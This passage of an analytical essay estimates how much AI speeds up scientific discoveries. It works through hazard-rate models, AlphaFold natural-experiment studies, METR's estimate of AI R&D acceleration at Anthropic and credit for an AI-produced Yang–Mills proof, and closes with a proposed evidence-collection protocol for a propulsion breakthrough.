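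| Chance within 20 years | 18% | 45% | Nearly 100% |
| Chance within 20 years, if the engine has a 10% chance of being possible | 1.8% | 4.5% | 10% |

The average is finite because the model assumes that people would eventually succeed. The bottom row covers only engines that need new physics, which excludes fusion rockets and laser sails, and even 10% may be too high. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) says that the chance of a future physics discovery greatly affecting humanity may be small, but is probably much larger than most physicists think. Most such discoveries would have nothing to do with engines.

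Which input matters most depends on the question. For the number of years saved, it is usually the baseline hazard rate:

| Hazard rate without AI | Years saved, m = 3 | Years saved, m = 30 | Chance within 20 years, m = 3 | Chance within 20 years, m = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 7 | 10 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% a year | 67 | 97 | 45% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% a year | 667 | 967 | 6% | 45% |

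At a baseline rate of 1%, raising m from 3 to 30 saves another 30 years, and an infinitely fast AI would save only about three more. Lowering the baseline rate to 0.1% makes the years saved ten times larger, because human researchers would have taken ten times as long. A forecaster who expects only a modest speedup from AI can therefore still estimate that it would save a very large number of years, if they are pessimistic about human researchers.

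The chance of an engine soon depends on the product of m and h. One forecaster might combine a baseline rate of 1% with an m of 3, and another a rate of 0.1% with an m of 30. Both would give a 45% chance of success within 20 years, but the second's estimate of the years saved would be more than 14 times the first's. We could not learn which of them was right by seeing whether the engine arrives on time.

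We can also work backwards from Cotra's forecast of near-light-speed spacecraft after "a year or two". For a 50% chance of success within two years, m × h has to be about 0.35. AI would have to multiply a baseline rate of 1% a year by 35, or a rate of 0.1% by 350.

### Where the simple model misleads

A constant hazard rate implies that success is as likely in the first year as in any later year, if it hasn't already happened. With m at 30 and h at 1%, there is a 26% chance of an engine within one year and a 78% chance within five. A constant rate might be reasonable for a theorist's insight, but it makes little sense for an engine that needs a new factory, a series of prototypes and a flight test. If those steps take at least ten years, the chance within five years is zero, whatever the value of m.

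This problem barely shows in the long-run average. Suppose that ten of the 100 years are an unavoidable minimum and AI makes the other 90 pass 30 times as fast. The average wait is then 13 years, so AI saves 87 years instead of the 97 it would save by speeding up all 100. But a prediction of a launch within five years would be badly wrong, because the unavoidable part alone takes ten.

The multiplier is also unlikely to stay constant. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical production will speed up later than AI research, and more slowly. AI would first direct human workers, then robots would take over the factories, and finally nanotechnology would build things on a very small scale. If m were 3 for ten years and 30 after that, the chance of an engine would be 26% in the first ten years and 96% within 20, and no single value of m gives both figures.

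A less obvious error is to average the possible values of an uncertain input before calculating the chance of success. Suppose a forecaster thinks that m is equally likely to be 3 or 30, and the baseline rate is 1% a year. The chance of success within 20 years is 45% if m is 3 and nearly 100% if m is 30, so the forecaster should estimate 72%, the average of the two. Using the average m, 16.5, would give 96%. That is too high because a high multiplier can't raise the chance of success above 100%, so it can't fully offset the possibility of a low one.

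The same mistake has the opposite effect on years saved. If the baseline rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% and m is 30, the average saving is about 530 years. Putting the average rate, 0.55%, into the formula gives only 176. The larger figure comes mostly from the 0.1% case, in which people without AI would need a thousand years on average, so the forecaster should report the two cases separately.

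The values of m above compare AI with human researchers working alone. If the baseline already includes AGI that multiplies the hazard rate by 20, the average wait without superhuman AI is five years. Superhuman AI with an m of 30 would then bring the engine forward by less than two years instead of 97.

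## Measuring AI's share of a discovery after the event

Once an engine has flown, its date is known, but nobody can observe when it would have flown if researchers had lacked the AI. The number of years saved would therefore still be an estimate, though a much better one if people had collected the right evidence during the research.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Suppose propulsion laboratories complete 10 major engine tests in the five years before superhuman AI arrives and 40 in the five years after. AI may be responsible for only part of this fourfold increase. Perhaps the number of tests was already growing by half every five years, which would have brought it to 15, and new funding would have raised it to 25 with or without AI. AI then accounts only for the rise from 25 to 40, a factor of 1.6. The 15 and the 25 are guesses, however, because neither outcome actually happened.

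Comparing laboratories that use AI with those that don't cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general rise in funding. However, the best laboratories may adopt AI first, which would make AI look more useful than it is. Laboratories that don't use AI also benefit from it, since they run software that AI wrote, buy lasers that AI designed and read papers that AI helped to produce. If AI doubles its users' output and raises everyone else's by half, the measured speed-up would be only 1.33 rather than 2.

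In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lot which tasks people may use AI for, so the best laboratories can't select themselves into the AI group. This works for calculations or small pieces of design, but not for a breakthrough engine, because nobody would wait decades for the control group to finish. Recruitment is also getting harder because some software developers now refuse to join trials that might require them to work without AI. These developers are probably the ones who gain most from it.

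The next best thing is a case where AI suddenly helped with some problems and not with similar ones. Protein research provides one.

### AlphaFold as a natural experiment

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. It folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold 2, usually called AlphaFold, is an AI model from Google DeepMind that predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Google DeepMind released about 365,000 predictions in July 2021 and had released more than 200 million a year later.

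*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) uses this release to study AI's effect on research. In the paper's data, scientists deposited about 8,500 experimental structures a year in the main public database between 2017 and early 2024, not counting near-duplicates. At that rate, 200 million structures would take more than 23,000 years. That would be an absurd estimate of the time saved, because nobody would have tried to solve most of those proteins and a prediction can't always replace an experiment.

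Hill and Stein instead compared two groups among some 547,000 well-documented proteins. About 8% already had an experimental structure when the predictions came out, so biologists learned little new about their shapes. The rest had none. Anything that affected protein research as a whole, such as a change in funding, should have affected both groups. Hill and Stein therefore measured how much research on the unsolved proteins grew relative to research on the solved ones:

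effect = (unsolved after / unsolved before) / (solved after / solved before) − 1

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that research on the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold. Nobody can prove that, but the two groups followed similar trends in the years before its release.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) compared people instead of proteins in their Innovation Growth Lab report, *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*. They matched researchers who had built on AlphaFold with other structural biologists who had similar earlier careers. They also studied people who had adopted other important new methods in the field, some AI-based and some not.

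| Outcome | Compared with | Estimate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on unsolved proteins, apart from those reporting structures | Solved proteins | 16–25% more, reaching 35–40% by 2024 | Hill and Stein |
| Early drug tests on unsolved proteins | Solved proteins | No clear change | Hill and Stein |
| Experimental structures from the whole field | The years before AlphaFold | No fall, and little or no rise | Hill and Stein |
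| Experimental structures from AlphaFold users | Other structural biologists | 45–49% more | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |
| Papers per researcher using AlphaFold | Other structural biologists | 2.5% more | Ampudia Vicente and Richardson |

The increase in the first row is relative, so it doesn't necessarily mean that scientists did more research overall. Suppose they published 1,000 papers a year on each group before AlphaFold, and afterwards 1,100 on the unsolved proteins and 900 on the solved ones. The formula gives an effect of 22%, but the total is still 2,000 papers a year. Hill and Stein describe their result as a shift in research towards proteins that few people had studied.

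There is good evidence that AlphaFold caused the shift. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers on solved proteins did. Hill and Stein also used an arbitrary cutoff in the public database, which has no predictions for proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids. Among unsolved proteins with 10 to 50 amino acids, research on those with predictions rose about 14-fold relative to research on those without. That figure is far too uncertain to take literally, since the plausible range for 2024 alone runs from 2-fold to 200-fold, but it also suggests that AlphaFold caused the shift.

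### More structures, but not yet more drugs

AlphaFold users in one study submitted almost 50% more experimental structures than similar researchers, while the other study found that the field as a whole produced about as many as before. Both findings can be true. If a fifth of structural biologists used AlphaFold and each submitted 47% more structures, the total would rise by only about 9%, which could be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The users may also have solved proteins that others would have solved anyway.

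Or the users might have submitted more structures anyway. A laboratory that has just hired three people and bought a new microscope is likely both to try AlphaFold and to submit more structures. Matching researchers on their past careers wouldn't reveal this. Hill and Stein cite research showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

People who adopt any promising method early may be unusually ambitious, so it helps to compare AlphaFold users with adopters of other new methods. Papers building on AlphaFold received 25–30% more citations, but so did papers building on the other methods. The extra citations may therefore have little to do with AlphaFold in particular. AlphaFold users had a larger lead in experimental structures than the other adopters did, which is better evidence that AlphaFold itself helped, though Ampudia Vicente and Richardson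 present their results as associations.

Predicted structures can lead to more experiments because they make the most common kind easier. Researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the shape, which is much easier if they can start from the shape of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, someone had to have worked out that similar shape by experiment. Now a prediction will often do. By early 2024, when researchers used this shortcut on a protein without a close solved relative, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time. AI and experiments complemented each other, like the farmers and machines in Cotra's example, so it is hard to assign each a separate share of the result.

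Drug research has been slower to benefit. An early step in finding a drug is testing whether small molecules bind to a protein. Hill and Stein found no increase in such tests on the newly predicted proteins in the three years after the release, although the data are noisy and drug companies keep many of their tests private. A shortage of suitable proteins probably doesn't explain this, because by one estimate drugs could target as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. Hill and Stein think biologists may first have to learn what the newly predicted proteins do and whether they matter in disease. Such research is growing, so the drug tests may come later.

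In a somewhat more encouraging result, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that clinical articles were twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold, but the researchers who used it saw no such increase in clinical citations across their work as a whole. A study of AI in propulsion could similarly find many more engine designs but hardly any change in the date of the first flight.

### How far ahead was AlphaFold?

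Neither study estimates when someone else would have matched AlphaFold's accuracy. Some evidence comes from CASP, a contest that has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Teams predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have solved but not yet published, and judges score each prediction from 0 to 100. The judges had long treated a score of 90 as matching the accuracy of an experiment. According to Hill and Stein, up to 2016 the winning team's average score rarely exceeded 40. The first version of AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

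The runner-up in 2020 was David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. In the 2021 *Nature* paper that introduced AlphaFold 2, John Jumper and colleagues gave its typical error in placing the protein's backbone as 0.96 ångströms, about a ten-billionth of a metre, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. To catch up, the runner-up had to cut its error by a factor of 2.9, or about one and a half halvings. That would take about three years if errors halved every two years, and about eight if they halved every five.

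Baker's team actually came close to AlphaFold's accuracy in less than eight months, with a program called RoseTTAFold that it published in July 2021. But by then the team knew that such accuracy was possible, and Google DeepMind had outlined its method at the contest. RoseTTAFold shows how quickly a strong rival could follow, which is easier than getting there first. A reasonable guess is that Google DeepMind brought this accuracy forward by one to eight years.

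That guess covers only Google DeepMind's contribution, however, and AI's could be much larger. Baker's laboratory also used neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. If the baseline excludes neural networks altogether, the relevant evidence is the slow progress before 2016, and AI could have saved decades. Similarly, if two competing propulsion teams both used superhuman AI, the gap between them would measure how much the winning team mattered, but not what either could have done with human researchers alone.

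### METR's estimate for Anthropic

If everyone in a field has used AI, researchers can still extend an earlier trend and measure how far recent progress departs from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) applies this method to AI research and concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

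Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR made this estimate. Over 11 weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many AI tests. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

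METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and other causes for about 0.2. Without AI's added contribution, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before, and the past year's progress would have taken about 19 months, so AI saved roughly seven months. The saving is probably smaller, because METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

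Anthropic's researchers were already using AI to write code during the earlier period, in 2024 and 2025, so the comparison is between stronger and weaker AI rather than between AI and no AI. The comparison also assumes the earlier period was typical, and METR acknowledges that progress may have been unusually slow then.

Other changes could explain part of the acceleration too. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks some of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, partly through reinforcement learning, rather than from greater research effort. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training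 was not the cause, but a better training method could still have been.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold. Anthropic's progress comes partly from larger training runs, so better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding those methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because researchers are also using up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. A report on the same year of research could therefore say that AI made researchers ten times as fast, nearly doubled the pace of progress, or saved seven months.

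Outsiders can check little of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the project, adds that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are also redacted. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it needs companies to keep giving it access.

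Even the acceleration of AI R&D is hard to see from outside. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone looking only at released models could argue that there was a single jump in an otherwise steady pace, but the internal models rule that out. A company with a promising engine would have similar reasons for secrecy, and a government that saw a military use for it would have stronger ones.

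Forecasts published beforehand can make up for some of the missing evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. Because they had published that forecast, readers don't have to rely on their memory of what they expected. But the forecast was about how much AI would help, and estimating the years saved also requires a forecast of what would happen without AI.

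### Credit for the Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof raised a question about credit that an estimate of the years saved could not answer. Five physicists and mathematicians reviewed the proof and reported two shortcomings in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the reviewers wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also report that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited".

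If the committee is right, earlier researchers deserve more of the credit than they received. The AI could still have saved many years. Suppose people had worked out nine-tenths of a proof by 1995 and then lost interest. An AI that supplied the last tenth in 2026 would deserve a modest share of the credit, but it would have saved 34 years if nobody else would have returned to the problem until 2060.

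Some evidence suggests that few people were close to a proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes for Quantum Field Theory, Partially Solving Yang-Mills Millennium Problem* (2026) describes the area as dormant until a pair of breakthroughs revived it, which suggests a late baseline date. However, Douglas and colleagues have received several submissions from other people working on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory. If one of them contained a correct proof that was nearly finished before OpenAI's announcement, and its creators had used no comparable AI, then OpenAI's AI saved almost no time. Its result would rely on earlier research just as much in either case.

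To divide the credit, someone has to trace each idea in the proof to where it first appeared. This is harder with AI, because a model trained on most of the literature may reuse a published idea without citing it, and its operators may not recognise it. Checking the proof by computer doesn't help, since that confirms only that each step follows from the ones before. People also have to check that the proof establishes the intended claim. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing its definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

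An AI-designed fusion rocket would raise the same issue on a larger scale. Its design would rely on decades of plasma experiments, magnet development and reactor accidents, most of which happened before the AI existed.

### When more papers don't mean more progress

Counting papers is not a reliable way to measure AI's effect, because the count can rise without any increase in discoveries. In their 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the number of papers has grown enormously over the past century, while many measures of scientific progress have stayed flat or declined. They conclude that something other than the production of papers is holding science back. If they are right, using AI to write more papers would do little to speed up discovery.

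They think AI could even slow science down. Reviewers and readers would have more research to sort through, and scientists might rely on models that predict well without helping anyone understand why. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept improving their predictions by adding more circles to the planets' paths. With better prediction tools, they might have held on to the wrong theory for longer.

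In autumn 2025, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere. It made the change because AI had made such papers so easy to write that arXiv was receiving large numbers of them.

Someone who measured progress by counting papers would have mistaken that surge for a burst of discovery. But the surge doesn't show that progress has stalled either, since the extra papers may include some excellent ones. AI may also ease the bottleneck in evaluating papers. It can check them as well as write them, as Karch's daily reviews by Astra show, and it may help readers find the few that matter.

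Paper counts can also make AI look less useful than it is. AlphaFold users published only 2.5% more papers than similar researchers, and by that measure alone a Nobel Prize-winning tool would look almost worthless. Paper counts can overstate progress too, since researchers published papers on the EmDrive for about 20 years though it never produced thrust. In propulsion, it would be better to track quantities that an engine depends on, such as the price of laser power, a fusion device's exhaust speed on a test stand, or how many hours a reactor runs without failing.

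### A protocol for a propulsion breakthrough

Much of the evidence missing from these cases would have been easy to collect at the time. Propulsion researchers can still collect such evidence in their own field, starting with dated forecasts. Forecasters should choose a precise milestone, such as a one-gram craft that reaches a tenth of light speed and sends back a signal. Each year, they should publish a probability distribution for the milestone's date under each baseline, including one where AI stays at today's level and one where AI improves but stays below superhuman level. They should also state how much funding they assume for each baseline.

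Nobody will be able to score the baseline forecasts directly once superhuman AI has changed the course of research. The forecasters should therefore also predict nearer events, such as the price of laser power in 2028 or whether NASA's nuclear electric spacecraft launches that year. Those who do well on these deserve more weight, though skill at forecasting two years ahead may not carry over to forecasting a century ahead.

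A successful flight would also change the baseline forecast, because it would prove that the engine is possible. In the invented example from the first section, human researchers had a 50% chance of building the engine by 2140 and a 25% chance of never building it, which included a 10% chance that physics forbids it. A flight would rule out that 10%, so the forecaster should divide the other probabilities by 0.9. The chance by 2140 rises to 56%, and the median baseline date moves from 2140 to about 2130. If superhuman AI produced the engine in 2045, the median number of years saved would be about 85 instead of 95.

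The team building the engine should log every important step, recording whether a person or an AI proposed the idea, which earlier work it drew on, how long the step took, and what else the project was waiting for at the time. The last item matters because an AI that finishes a calculation a month early doesn't speed up the project if the test stand is busy until summer. The log should include failed attempts, which people tend to forget once something works. To protect trade secrets, the team could leave sealed copies with an independent body that opens them after an agreed number of years. Such a log might have prevented the confusion over which AI models had disproved Grad's conjecture.

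Laboratories should also keep today's AI models in working order. After a breakthrough, someone could give a model from 2026 the same design problem, with only the tools and data available in 2026. Its training data would predate the solution. If the model found a workable design within a few weeks, superhuman AI was unnecessary for that step. A failure would show less, because a different prompt or a longer run might have succeeded.

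An independent group should survey rival teams every year and record their best results, budgets, staff and AI systems. It has to do this before anyone announces a breakthrough, because rivals may abandon their work or copy the winner afterwards. If the runner-up's lasers are still eight times too expensive when the first laser-pushed craft flies, and prices halve every three years, the runner-up is nine years behind. If the runner-up had expert-level AI and the winner had superhuman AI, those nine years are a rough estimate of how much sooner the more capable AI brought the breakthrough. There may be no team without AI for comparison, which would leave only the dated forecasts.

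Finally, a separate team should build and test its own copy of the engine. As with the Yang–Mills proof, the team should decide for itself what would count as success. It should also use different test equipment from the original team, so that it doesn't repeat a hidden error like the one in the EmDrive's mount.

Building the copy would also help to estimate AI's contribution. Suppose superhuman AI and its robots built the first engine in two years, and a human team with complete plans took eight years to build the second. The six-year difference would come from faster construction, since the human team did not have to invent anything. Any further years saved would have to come from the theory, design and experiments that led to the plans.
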